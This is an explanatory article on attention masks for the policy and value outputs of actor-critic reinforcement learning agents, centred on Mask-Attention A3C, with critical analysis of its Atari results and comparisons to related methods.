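# Separate policy and value attention masks in actor-critic agents

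## Why an actor-critic agent has two outputs to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. An actor-critic agent, a common type, uses each observation to compute both a probability for every available action and an estimate of how much reward is still to come. When the observation is an image, researchers often explain such an agent with a heat map that is bright where the pixels mattered. The pixels that influence the choice of action may differ from those that influence the reward estimate, so an actor-critic agent needs a map for each. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) proposed Mask-Attention A3C, an agent that produces both maps as it plays.

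### Policy, return, value and advantage

Much of the work on such maps uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, run in an emulator. The network usually receives a reduced version of the screen. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) converted each frame to greyscale, halved its resolution, cropped it to 80 × 80 pixels and rescaled the brightness to between 0 and 1. The agent then picks a joystick action. Ms. Pac-Man has nine, including the diagonals and "do nothing". The emulator returns the next frame and the points scored, which provide the reward.

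The policy, π(a|s), is the probability the agent gives to action a in state s. The state here is the current frame together with whatever the network retains of earlier ones. The discounted return adds up the reward from time t onward:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is typically 0.99 in Atari work, so a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. The state value V(s) is the average return from state s if the agent goes on following its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same average on the condition that the agent takes action a first. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

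A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than the agent's usual play from that state. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

### How A3C trains the actor and the critic

A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic) is a training method from Mnih, Badia and colleagues' *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Many copies of the agent play in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and all update one shared set of weights. Mnih and colleagues ran 16 copies on a single machine without a graphics processor.

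The network begins with a trunk of convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one number at each position. These numbers form a feature map, and each of its cells covers a patch of the frame. In the Atari agents of Mnih and colleagues, a layer of 16 filters fed a layer of 32, followed by a layer of 256 ordinary units. Two heads share all of these layers. The policy head ends in a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The value head is a single linear unit that outputs V(s).

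Each copy plays for up to five steps and then works backwards through them. It starts from the critic's estimate of the last state, or from zero if the game has ended, and at each earlier step it multiplies the running total by γ and adds the reward received there. This gives an estimated return R for every step, from which come three terms that training tries to make small:

- policy loss: −log π(a|s) · (R − V(s))
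- value loss: (R − V(s))²
- entropy term: −β · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Suppose the critic estimates a state's value at 5 and the return is 6. The difference R − V(s) is +1, so the update makes the action just taken more likely and raises the estimate towards 6. If the return had been 3, the update would have made the same action less likely, even though 3 points is still a gain. The difference is an estimate of the advantage, which the critic is there to supply. The critic is a learned measuring instrument and "not a second agent", in the words of the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The third term discourages the agent from settling on one action too early, because the entropy H(π) is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. Mnih and colleagues set the term's weight β to 0.01.

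In the policy loss, R − V(s) counts as a plain number. The gradient passes through log π(a|s) and nowhere else, which decides which weights each term can change:

| Term | Shared trunk | Policy head | Value head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy loss | changes it | changes it | no effect |
| Entropy term | changes it | changes it | no effect |
| Value loss | changes it | no effect | changes it |

Anyone who implements this with automatic differentiation has to explicitly stop the gradient at R − V(s). Otherwise, gradients from the policy loss also update the value head, which trains the critic to reduce that loss instead of predicting the return.

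### The critic is idle during play

During training, the critic's estimate sets the sign and size of every policy update, and in a shared network the value loss also trains the trunk that feeds the actor. Researchers disagree about how much the actor depends on this shared training. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that policy gradients are sparse and noisy, and they cite earlier experiments in which agents with two separate networks made no progress on many tasks. By contrast, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, an agent with separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. Both agents were trained with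 PPO, a later actor-critic method.

The critic still influences the actor after the two are separated. In the same experiments, the separated actor's features held 37% more information about state value than the shared features, although no value gradient reached them. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data. Through the advantage, the critic biases the policy towards situations whose images hold more information about value, and the actor's features capture roughly the same fraction of that information as the shared features did.

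Once training stops, the value output no longer affects what the agent does. In the A3C algorithm, the agent draws each action from π(a|s) and uses V(s) only in the updates, so deleting the value head from a trained agent would not change how it plays. Some robotics work depends on this. In *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), the critic receives privileged information that the deployed robot will not have, which does no harm because only the actor goes onto the robot. *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same arrangement for agents trained in simulation, where the critic receives the simulator's internal state, the actor receives only images, and the critic is not used at test time.

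In a test of an explanation, changing only the value head during play cannot affect the score, however important that head was in training. Changing the image or the trunk can affect it, because the policy head also depends on them.

### Why the two outputs may need different pixels

Rearranging the definition of the advantage gives

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)

The value is one number for the whole state, and the advantages rank the actions within it. If an image feature adds the same amount to every Q(s,a), V(s) rises by that amount and the advantages do not change.

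In an invented game, a ship can steer left or right, and a rock blocks one side. A lamp at the top of the screen is lit when the player will receive a bonus whatever the ship does. The bonus is worth 3 points after discounting. The agent chooses by a softmax over its action values.

| Frame | Q(left) | Q(right) | π(left) | π(right) | V | A(left) | A(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on the left, lamp lit | 4 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 5.76 | −1.76 | +0.24 |
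| Rock on the left, lamp dark | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.76 | −1.76 | +0.24 |
| Rock on the right, lamp lit | 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 5.76 | +0.24 | −1.76 |
| No rock, lamp lit | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |

Darkening the lamp lowers the value by 3 points without changing the policy. Moving the rock to the other side reverses the policy but doesn't change the value, while removing the rock changes the policy and slightly changes the value. A good value map should therefore show the lamp, and a good policy map should show the rock. The rock may also appear on the value map, depending on whether the tester moves it or removes it. Most objects in real games probably affect both outputs, as removing the rock does. For example, a nearby enemy lowers the expected score and also affects the agent's next move. The two maps should therefore overlap in some places and differ in others.

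An A3C agent has no action values to put through a softmax, but the argument survives. Let a feature raise the return of every action by the same amount c. The average policy update then gains the extra term

c · Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = c · ∇Σ π(a|s) = c · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. On average, then, the policy loss gives the actor no reason to encode the lamp. That is weaker than a guarantee that the actor ignores it. In a shared trunk the value loss will have put the lamp into the features anyway, and the policy head may pick up an accidental correlation with it.

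*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a less artificial example from chess. In one position, the program Stockfish traps the black rook and queen with a bishop move, and White's own queen has no part in the tactic. Removing White's queen makes every move worse by roughly the same amount, so it greatly changes the value of the position but hardly affects the choice of move. Earlier saliency methods marked White's queen as important. Puri and colleagues instead measured the change in a softmax over the action values, which a uniform shift does not affect, so their method did not mark the queen as important.

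The critic's value estimate may also depend on pixels that have no effect on the game. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja whose opening screens differ only in decoration. The right move is the same in both, but a standard agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. The reward is 10 at the goal and nothing before it, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening screens would have values of about 7.9 and 6.1. Nothing on the opening screens causes this difference, but a critic can fit it by associating the short level's black background with a higher value than the long level's blue background. A value map that highlights the background may therefore accurately show what the critic uses.

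*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes the same distinction using the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. Each sign gives a direction and a distance. The car follows the direction and uses the distance only to predict how much of the journey remains. They argue that explaining behaviour and explaining a prediction are separate tasks, which much earlier work conflated. The conference paper they built on, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), states more directly that attributions computed on a value function explain its predictions but not the agent's behaviour.

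*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives limited evidence that trained networks split in this way. Its network has one stream for V and another for A, and the paper shows a gradient map for each on the driving game Enduro. With no car close ahead, the value map was bright on the road, on the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score, while the advantage map was nearly blank. With a car directly in front, the advantage map was bright too. The maps match what the equation predicts, but they come from two frames chosen as illustrations, and the network was designed with the split.

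Garcin and colleagues made broader measurements, comparing the features of separated actors and critics with those of a shared network. Information about which level the agent was playing fell by 20% in the actor and rose by 35% in the critic. Information about which action the agent had just taken rose by 23% in the actor and fell by 48% in the critic. They explain the difference with an imaginary assembly line where an agent accepts or rejects parts. The actor's features need to show only whether the current part is defective, while the critic's need to show how many parts are left. An agent with only the critic's ideal features could not tell good parts from bad. These results concern information in features rather than locations on a screen, so they make it likely that the actor's and critic's attention maps differ, but don't show where.

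### Masks inside the network and maps computed afterwards

One way to get separate maps for the policy and the value is to compute saliency maps after training, by disturbing the input or computing a gradient and recording how much each output responds. Greydanus and colleagues blurred small regions of the input to make one map for the policy and another for the value, using an A3C agent whose two outputs came from a single final layer. An agent therefore does not need two masks to have two maps. The method works on any trained agent without changing its weights, but it requires extra computation for every frame.

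An attention mask is a grid of numbers inside the network that multiplies the feature maps cell by cell. A sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), keeps each number between 0 and 1. Values near 0 suppress the features at their location, and values near 1 leave them almost unchanged. Because the network uses the mask to compute its output, the mask is available after one ordinary pass. The mask also affects training, so the same training without masks would produce a different agent.

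A mask can only work as a map if its cells correspond to places on the screen. But many Atari agents carry information from frame to frame with an LSTM, a recurrent layer whose memory is a flat list of numbers with no spatial positions. Itaya and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a ConvLSTM, which updates its memory by convolution and so keeps the spatial grid.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates intrinsic explanations, where the policy is readable by design, from post-hoc ones, which come after learning. A masked network fits neither label well. Unlike a saliency map, the mask is a step in the network's computation, but the layers on either side of it are still opaque. A bright cell shows only that features passed through the mask, and later layers may give them no weight. A dark cell is better evidence because little from that cell gets past the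 mask, though neighbouring cells cover overlapping patches of the frame and may carry some of the same pixels.

In Mask-Attention A3C, each mask is applied after the network splits into actor and critic branches. The value mask therefore affects V(s) during training, and V(s) affects the advantage. During play, the critic isn't used to choose actions, so setting the whole value mask to zero would not change the action probabilities.

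## Building and training an agent with two masks

### From image recognition to Atari games

Mask-Attention A3C takes its masking step from an image classifier, the Attention Branch Network. An earlier technique, class activation mapping, produced heat maps during a classifier's ordinary computation, but it needed simpler final layers, which could reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, this change raised one network's error rate from 26.24% to 27.42%. *Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018) kept the usual final layers and added a side branch to produce the map. With this design, the same network's error rate was 25.55%, lower than the 26.24% it had without a map.

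An image passes through their network in four steps:

1. The first layers turn the image into a stack of feature maps, g. Each map in the stack is a channel.
2. The side branch computes one map per category and averages each over the whole image, which gives the branch a classification of its own.
3. A 1 × 1 convolution merges the category maps into a single map, M. A convolution of this size takes a weighted sum across the channels at one position and uses no neighbouring positions. A sigmoid then keeps each cell of M between 0 and 1.
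4. M multiplies every channel of g, and the final layers classify the result.

Fukui and colleagues tried two formulas for the multiplication:

g′ = M · g

g′ = (1 + M) · g

With M · g, a cell where M is 0 loses its features entirely. With (1 + M) · g, the multiplier runs from 1 to 2, so a cell where M is 0 keeps its features at full strength. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, both formulas lowered the error rate at all five depths tested of a standard network called ResNet, and (1 + M) · g did better at four of them. With 110 layers, the error rate was 24.14% without a map, 23.28% with M · g and 22.82% with (1 + M) · g, which became the default.

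Category labels train this map directly. The total loss adds two classification losses, one for the side branch and one for the final layers, so the map has to come from features that can identify the category by themselves.

Fukui and colleagues also built a version for networks that perform several tasks on one image. They argued that a single map cannot highlight a different region for each task, so they gave each task its own map. This version used the plain product M · g. On a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the maps highlighted the mouth, eyes, beard or hair, depending on the attribute. An actor-critic agent has a similar problem because it produces two outputs from one frame. The paper ends with a plan to apply the method to reinforcement learning, which has no labels, and three of the four researchers later worked on Mask-Attention A3C.

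Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues masked only the policy branch in the first version, which they described in *Visual explanation using Attention mechanism in A3C*, a 2020 paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. In 2021, Itaya and colleagues added a mask to the value branch. They reasoned that existing maps explained only the immediate choice of action, while the state value reflects what the agent expects from the future and so reveals more about its strategy. A third version, from 2024, added a loss for the masks. All three versions are called Mask-Attention A3C, so readers can't tell from the name how many masks an agent has or how they were trained.

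### The forward pass

The 2021 agent processes each frame as follows:

| Stage | Operation | Output channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Greyscale frame, 80 × 80 pixels | 1 |
| Feature extractor | Three convolutions | 32, then 32, then 64 |
| Memory | ConvLSTM | 64 |
| Each branch | One convolution, then ReLU | 32 |
| Each mask | 1 × 1 convolution, then sigmoid | Probably 1 |
| Policy output | Fully connected layer, then softmax | One number per action |
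| Value output | Fully connected layer | One number |

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a fully connected layer, every input has its own weight for every output.

The size of the grid depends on how far each convolution moves its filter at each step. If each of the three convolutions halves the width and height, for example, the 80 × 80 frame becomes a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell then corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 pixels, although its values also depend on pixels outside that block. A mask on this grid has only 100 cells, so it could not separate two objects that are a few pixels apart. Enlarging the mask to the size of the frame makes it look smoother but adds no detail.

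The ConvLSTM keeps two stacks of maps from frame to frame, a memory C and an output H. When new features X arrive from the feature extractor, convolutions over X and the previous H compute four further stacks: the candidate content g and the gates i, f and o. The gates pass through a sigmoid. The update, cell by cell, is

C ← f · C + i · g

H ← o · tanh(C)

Gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, i sets how much new content enters, and o sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. The implementation has to carry C and H from one frame to the next and reset both when a new game begins. Because of this memory, a mask can be bright where an object was a few frames earlier, even if nothing is visible there now.

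Call the ConvLSTM's output Z. The two branches then compute

Fₚ = ReLU(Kₚ ∗ Z) and Fᵥ = ReLU(Kᵥ ∗ Z)

Mₚ = σ(kₚ ∗ Z) and Mᵥ = σ(kᵥ ∗ Z)

F′ₚ = Fₚ · Mₚ and F′ᵥ = Fᵥ · Mᵥ

Here ∗ is convolution, σ is the sigmoid, K denotes the branch's ordinary filters and k is the mask's 1 × 1 filter. The subscripts p and v stand for policy and value. The masked features F′ₚ and F′ᵥ go straight to the output layers. Itaya and colleagues chose the plain product, one of the two formulas in the Attention Branch Network.

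The 2021 paper is ambiguous on two points, and these equations reflect one reading of each. Itaya and colleagues apply the 1 × 1 convolution to "the feature map sₜ", but elsewhere they use sₜ for the state, so the input could be Z, as above, or the branch's own features F. They also give the convolution's size as 1 × 1 × the number of channels, which could mean a single filter that spans all the input channels and yields one map, or a set of filters that yields a separate mask for every channel.

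Each branch's mask is probably a single map computed from Z. The paper describes the mask as being computed alongside the branch's convolution, and it shows one heat map per branch. The Attention Branch Network also reduces its map to one channel. If there were 32 masks per branch, a single heat map would have to be an average, which can look grey where half of the masks are open and half are closed. Itaya and colleagues have released their training code, and anyone reproducing their scores should follow it on both points.

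On the more likely reading, each mask has 64 weights and one bias, so the two masks add 130 parameters to the network. A ConvLSTM with 64 input and 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has about 295,000. The extra parameters are therefore unlikely to explain any difference in score between masked and unmasked agents.

The two masks also share everything except those weights. At each cell, both take a weighted sum of the same 64 numbers and put it through a sigmoid. Neither mask can respond to an object that the shared layers have discarded, and the masks can respond differently to an object that remains only by weighting the 64 numbers differently.

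### How the masks learn

Itaya and colleagues trained each agent with 35 parallel workers, compared with the 16 that Mnih and colleagues used for the original A3C. The learning rate was 0.0001 and the discount factor was 0.99. Training stopped after 10⁸ steps across all workers. Each episode ended when the game ended or when it reached a step limit, which is 10⁴ in one copy of the paper and 10⁸ in another. The smaller limit is more plausible because 10⁸ steps is the length of the whole training run.

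The 2021 paper describes no separate loss for the masks. With no labels to learn from, a mask changes only because it affects an output. The policy loss and the entropy term train the policy mask, and the value loss trains the value mask. For a loss L, the gradient at one cell of a mask is

∂L/∂M = Σ (∂L/∂F′) · F

where the sum runs over the branch's 32 channels. Training brightens the mask where stronger features would reduce the loss and darkens it where they would increase the loss. If the features at a cell are zero, or the output layer gives them no weight, the sum is zero and nothing pushes the mask in that cell either way.

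The sigmoid also multiplies the gradient reaching the mask's weights by M(1 − M), which is 0.25 when the mask is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the mask is 0.01. The features behind the mask receive a gradient multiplied by M, so they also learn slowly where M is small. A mask that falls close to zero early in training could therefore keep useful features from developing. The risk is smaller than with separate weights for each cell, because all cells share the same 1 × 1 filter and an update from a cell where M is high can raise M in a cell where it is low.

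### Why brightness does not measure importance

The output layer receives the product of the mask and the features, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other:

| Cell | Feature | Mask | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The heat map shows A as five times as bright as B, although both pass on the same amount. Training can easily produce such differences. Multiplying the weights and biases of a branch's convolution by 10 multiplies all its features by 10, because ReLU preserves the ratios between positive numbers. Lowering the mask's bias by about 2.3 reduces a mask value of 0.1 to 0.011 and a value of 0.5 to 0.09. A dim mask can therefore become dimmer almost everywhere while larger features compensate, and the agent plays much as before. The two branches have separate convolutions, so the same brightness can also mean different things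 in the policy mask and the value mask.

The output layer's weights matter as well. In the 2021 agent only one fully connected layer follows the value mask, so the state value is an exact sum over the cells of the grid:

V = b + Σ M(x,y) · Σ w(x,y,c) · F(x,y,c)

The outer sum runs over positions (x,y) and the inner sum over channels c, and w and b are the output layer's weights and bias. A cell with a mask of 0.9 and an inner sum of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the value. A cell with a mask of 0.1 and an inner sum of 20 adds 2, over twenty times as much, even though its mask looks almost black.

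Anyone who has the network's weights can plot each cell's contribution to V next to the mask, without extra passes through the network. The contributions can be negative, which a mask cannot show. For example, a nearby enemy and a nearby prize may be equally bright on the value mask even though the enemy lowers the estimate and the prize raises it.

The same calculation works for the policy up to the softmax, with one sum for each action. Subtracting the cell's average contribution across the actions leaves only the part that affects the choice, because adding the same amount to every action's sum doesn't change the softmax output.

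Even an exact sum of cell contributions applies only to the masked grid. The earlier convolutions and the ConvLSTM have already moved information between cells and across frames, so a large contribution from one cell does not prove that the object drawn there caused it.

### A loss for the masks themselves

The mask gets no gradient where features have no effect, so training doesn't push it to go dark in irrelevant regions. At the start of training, when the mask's weights are close to zero, the sigmoid gives about 0.5 everywhere. A region that never affects either output can stay grey, or turn bright because its features resemble those of a region that matters.

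Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2024) introduced a Mask-attention Loss in *Mask-Attention A3C* to make the masks easier to interpret. The loss trains the agent to ignore regions that do not affect its decisions. They tested the agent on Atari games and a robot manipulation task, and concluded that the loss helps people analyse the agent's decisions. They also ran a survey in which users predicted the agent's behaviour.

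A generic penalty, which need not match their formula, shows how a loss can do this. It adds

λ · Σ M(x,y)

to the training loss, where λ is a small positive number. Every cell now has a constant cost for being bright. Where the features are useless, nothing opposes the penalty and the mask darkens. Where the features help, the policy or value loss pushes back, and the mask settles where the two pressures balance. If λ is too large, the penalty also darkens useful cells.

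The trade-off between mask and feature size weakens a penalty of this kind. An agent can reduce the penalty tenfold by making a dim mask ten times dimmer and its features ten times larger, with almost no change in what reaches the output layer. Anyone using such a penalty should therefore also limit feature size, for example by rescaling the features to a fixed average size before the mask. Otherwise a map may be darker only because the features are larger.

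A mask with a single bright spot is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, because other cells may still contribute through large features. In 2018, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues produced a separate value map for A3C agents. The 2024 paper overlooks this when it justifies its masks partly by claiming that earlier visual explanations had covered only the policy.

### What the masks did to the scores

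Itaya and colleagues claimed in 2021 that the masks improve play as well as explain it. To test this they trained four agents on each of six games: one without masks, one with only the policy mask, one with only the value mask, and one with both. The agent without masks was the same network with the masking step removed, so the comparison leaves out any effect of replacing the usual LSTM with a ConvLSTM. They trained each agent five times and reported the run with the highest average. These are the mean scores over 100 episodes:

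| Game | No mask | Policy mask only | Value mask only | Both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 662.0 | 595.8 | 606.9 | 640.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,573.3 | 4,833.8 | 4,044.5 | 5,314.1 |
| Space Invaders | 18,531.8 | 19,102.8 | 18,537.8 | 19,212.5 |
| Beamrider | 28,341.1 | 28,495.3 | 28,205.7 | 27,671.1 |
| Fishing Derby | 32.1 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 34.3 |
| Seaquest | 2,728.2 | 2,784.0 | 2,786.4 | 6,701.9 |

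Choosing the best of five runs makes these numbers hard to compare, and Itaya and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If two methods both average 1,000 points, but one has a standard deviation of 50 between runs and the other 200, their best runs would average about 1,058 and 1,233. The more variable method would look 17% better despite having the same mean.

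The agent with both masks outscored the unmasked agent in four of six games, and the agent with only the policy mask did so in five. If the policy-mask agent and the unmasked agent were equally likely to score higher in each game, the policy-mask agent would still come out ahead in five or more games 11% of the time. The results somewhat support Itaya and colleagues' conclusion that a mask on the policy branch raises the score, but six games are too few to establish it.

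Space Invaders fits that conclusion best. Adding the policy mask raised the mean score by 3.1% without a value mask and by 3.6% with one, while adding the value mask alone raised it by only 6 points. Itaya and colleagues attribute the gain to the policy mask's ability to emphasise the invaders and the defensive walls, which are relevant to the next action.

They give the same reason for Ms. Pac-Man, where the objects are cookies and enemies, but the results there are less consistent. The value mask lowered the mean score by 529 points when it was the only mask and raised it by 480 when the policy mask was also present. An explanation based on the policy branch alone does not predict this reversal. The two masks may interact during training, or the reversal may come from variation between runs.

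In Fishing Derby, Itaya and colleagues suggest that the masks emphasise the fish closest to the player, which is the quickest to catch. This could explain why the agent with only a policy mask gained 5.4 points. It cannot directly explain why the agent with only a value mask gained 4.0 points, because that mask could have helped only during training. The agent with both masks gained only 2.2 points, less than with either mask alone, which is also hard to explain this way.

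Itaya and colleagues found no significant difference in Beamrider. They argue that some enemies are targets and others are obstacles, and that the masks cannot distinguish them because they look alike. But a single-channel mask could not make that distinction in any game, because it only scales the features at each location. Information about what an object is has to come from the branch's 32 feature channels, and the mask doesn't change their proportions. Similar-looking enemies would also make the game harder for an unmasked agent, so their resemblance doesn't explain why masks fail to help.

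In Breakout, all three masked agents had lower mean scores than the unmasked agent. The agent with both masks averaged 640, compared with 662 for the unmasked agent. Every agent reached the maximum possible score of 864 in its best episode. Itaya and colleagues attribute the similar results to the game's simplicity, since the player only has to return a ball. That could explain why the masks didn't help, but it wouldn't explain the lower means.

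Chance could explain the loss. Breakout scores range from 0 to 864, so with a mean of 662, the standard deviation between episodes can be at most 366. If the scores varied as much as possible, the difference between two 100-episode means would have a standard error of about 53 points, more than twice the observed fall of 22. The actual spread may be much smaller, but without knowing it, nobody can tell whether the masks hurt the agent.

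The largest effect by far is in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for oxygen before its supply runs out. Itaya and colleagues report that only the agent with both masks learned to surface, and the scores support this. The other three agents averaged about 2,700 to 2,800, with best episodes of 2,760 or 2,820, as one would expect if they ran out of oxygen at about the same point in every game. The agent with both masks averaged 6,702 and reached 17,150 in its best episode. The wide gap between its mean and its maximum suggests that it did not use this skill equally well in every game.

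It is less clear that the masks were responsible. Itaya and colleagues say that the masks can emphasise the oxygen gauge, but an agent with one mask can emphasise it too. Even an unmasked agent can, because the gauge never moves and the fully connected layer has separate weights for every position. A more specific explanation would be that surfacing requires both masks, because the critic has to assign low values to states with little oxygen before it can reinforce surfacing, and the actor's decision to surface has to depend on the gauge. This would explain why neither mask was enough alone, but the unmasked network could do both too.

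Luck could also explain the result, because an agent must surface by accident before it can learn that surfacing helps. Suppose every run had a one-in-ten chance of learning to surface, whatever its masks. The chance that at least one of an agent's five runs learned to surface would then be 41%. The chance that exactly one of the four agents had such a run would be 34%, and the chance that only the agent with both masks did would be 8%. The published result is therefore some evidence for the masks, but a single successful run could have produced it. Reporting how many of each agent's five runs learned to surface would give much stronger evidence than the best score.

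## Choosing where the masks sit and which loss trains them

Mask-Attention A3C places one mask in the policy branch and one in the value branch, and trains each through its own branch's loss. Other agents place attention before the branches split, in the actor alone, or outside the trained agent. A mask's position determines which outputs depend on it, and the loss determines what it has to leave visible. The position and the loss can involve different branches, as when a mask filters the actor's input but is trained only through the critic's loss.

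### One map for both outputs

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an actor-critic agent for Atari games. The agent has four attention maps, none tied to a particular output. A convolutional network and a ConvLSTM turn each colour frame into a grid of 27 × 20 cells. The channels at each cell are divided into keys K, which determine the attention weights, and content U. Both also include 64 fixed channels that encode the cell's position.

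An ordinary LSTM at the top of the network then produces four vectors, called queries, from its state at the previous step. For each query q the agent computes

A(x,y) = exp(q · K(x,y)) / Σ exp(q · K(x′,y′))

answer = Σ A(x,y) · U(x,y)

where both sums run over the whole grid. The four answers go back into the LSTM, whose output supplies both the policy and V(s). The policy loss and the value loss therefore train all four maps together.

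The weights in each map must sum to 1, unlike those in a sigmoid mask. Raising the weight on one region therefore lowers it elsewhere, and the weights can't all be zero even when nothing on the screen matters. Visual information reaches the LSTM only through the four weighted sums, so a cell with a low weight should contribute little. Mott and colleagues checked this by setting every weight below a tenth of its map's maximum to zero and rescaling the others. Scores stayed about as high in all four games they tried.

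The attention maps alone don't show which output uses them, so Mott and colleagues applied Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method to both outputs. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy was most sensitive close to the player, where one map was bright, and the value was most sensitive along longer paths through the maze, where another map was bright. This suggests that maps can specialise without separate losses, but the evidence is a few illustrative frames, and the design doesn't enforce specialisation. A check that needs less computation would be to replace one answer at a time with its average over many frames and record how far π and V move. That takes four replacements per frame, while blurring takes one pass for every position tested.

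The agent's median score over 57 games was 407% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. A feedforward agent without attention reached 285%, but it also had a different, deeper convolutional network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

Mott and colleagues also replaced the queries with learned constants, so that the LSTM could no longer redirect attention. Over seven games the median score fell from 541% to 275%. Six of the scores dropped substantially, and only Seaquest improved, which they attribute to the fixed pattern in which its enemies appear. The 1 × 1 filter behind a mask in Mask-Attention A3C is also a learned constant, although its input comes from a ConvLSTM and carries memory. Seaquest was also the game where the two-mask agent made its largest gain.

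A shared mask can also be applied directly to the image. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2024) adds a three-layer convolutional network, the Masker, in front of a Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) agent. The Masker outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and multiplies the frame by it. The actor and critic both receive the masked frame, but only the critic's loss trains the Masker, which has about 0.2% of the agent's parameters. One advantage of masking pixels instead of features is that training cannot increase the original pixel values where the mask is low, although later layers can still amplify whatever gets through.

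Like the masks in Mask-Attention A3C, the Masker has no obvious reason to darken useless regions. Grooten and colleagues supplied one by blending training frames with random photographs. An irrelevant pixel then changes each time the agent revisits a stored frame, while the correct value estimate stays the same, so darkening the pixel removes noise. They trained agents on six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds and tested them with unfamiliar videos playing behind the scene:

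| Average return | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training frames | 175 | 183 |
| Frames blended with photographs | 481 | 664 |

The mask added 8 points without the photographs and 183 with them. Anyone who adds a mask to make an agent ignore its background should probably also vary the background during training.

Copying this loss into A3C is risky. SAC's critic estimates Q(s,a), so it needs the pixels that distinguish good actions from bad ones, but A3C's critic estimates only V(s). In the invented game with the rock and the lamp, V is 5.76 whichever side the rock is on, so a mask trained on that critic's loss could blur the rock's position without increasing the error, and the actor would lose the one thing it needs to steer. Grooten and colleagues left training the Masker on the actor's loss to future work. Even with a Q critic, the finished mask shows pixels that matter to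 either output without showing which output they matter to.

### Maps for the policy alone

Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, added self-attention to a PPO agent. Self-attention recomputes the features at each position as a weighted combination of features from other positions. The later paper on the Action Q-Transformer describes this work as visualising attention to the policy, but the attention layer sits in the convolutional network that processes the input, before any policy output. The published heat maps don't show its weights either. They come from Grad-CAM, a gradient method applied afterwards:

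αₖ = average over cells of ∂hₐ/∂Lₖ

map = ReLU(Σ αₖ · Lₖ)

Here Lₖ is the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and hₐ is the chosen action's score before the softmax. The map reflects the policy because it uses the gradient of hₐ, and replacing hₐ with V(s) in the same formula would give a value map. Subtracting the average score across actions first removes features that raise every score equally, as with the cell contributions in Mask-Attention A3C.

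Manchin and colleagues tested six versions on ten Atari games with three runs each. The simplest version beat ordinary PPO in five games. It raised the score in Demon Attack from 222,650 to 315,727 but lowered it in Frostbite from 2,503 to 1,481. This version adds the attention layer's output to its input features, so information can bypass the attention. Removing the bypass makes the attention weights a more complete account of what the network uses, but when they put attention after two layers and removed both bypasses, the Demon Attack score fell to 5,510.

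*Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (APRiL) trains two actor-critic agents in a simulator and masks only the actors' inputs. One actor receives the simulator's list of object positions and joint angles, and the other receives images. Both critics receive the simulator's state unmasked. Much of the method's benefit comes from aligning the two actors' attention, so it does not align a policy map with a value map.

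Alignment works through objects. A fixed table assigns each number in the state to an object, which turns the first actor's mask into an importance for each object. The simulator also supplies the outline of every object, and APRiL fills each outline with that object's importance to make a target map T. The image mask m then minimises

½ Σ (m − T)² / w − νQ

where w is the fraction of the image that the object at that pixel occupies, and ν weights the action value Q of the masked actor's choice. Dividing by w stops large objects from dominating.

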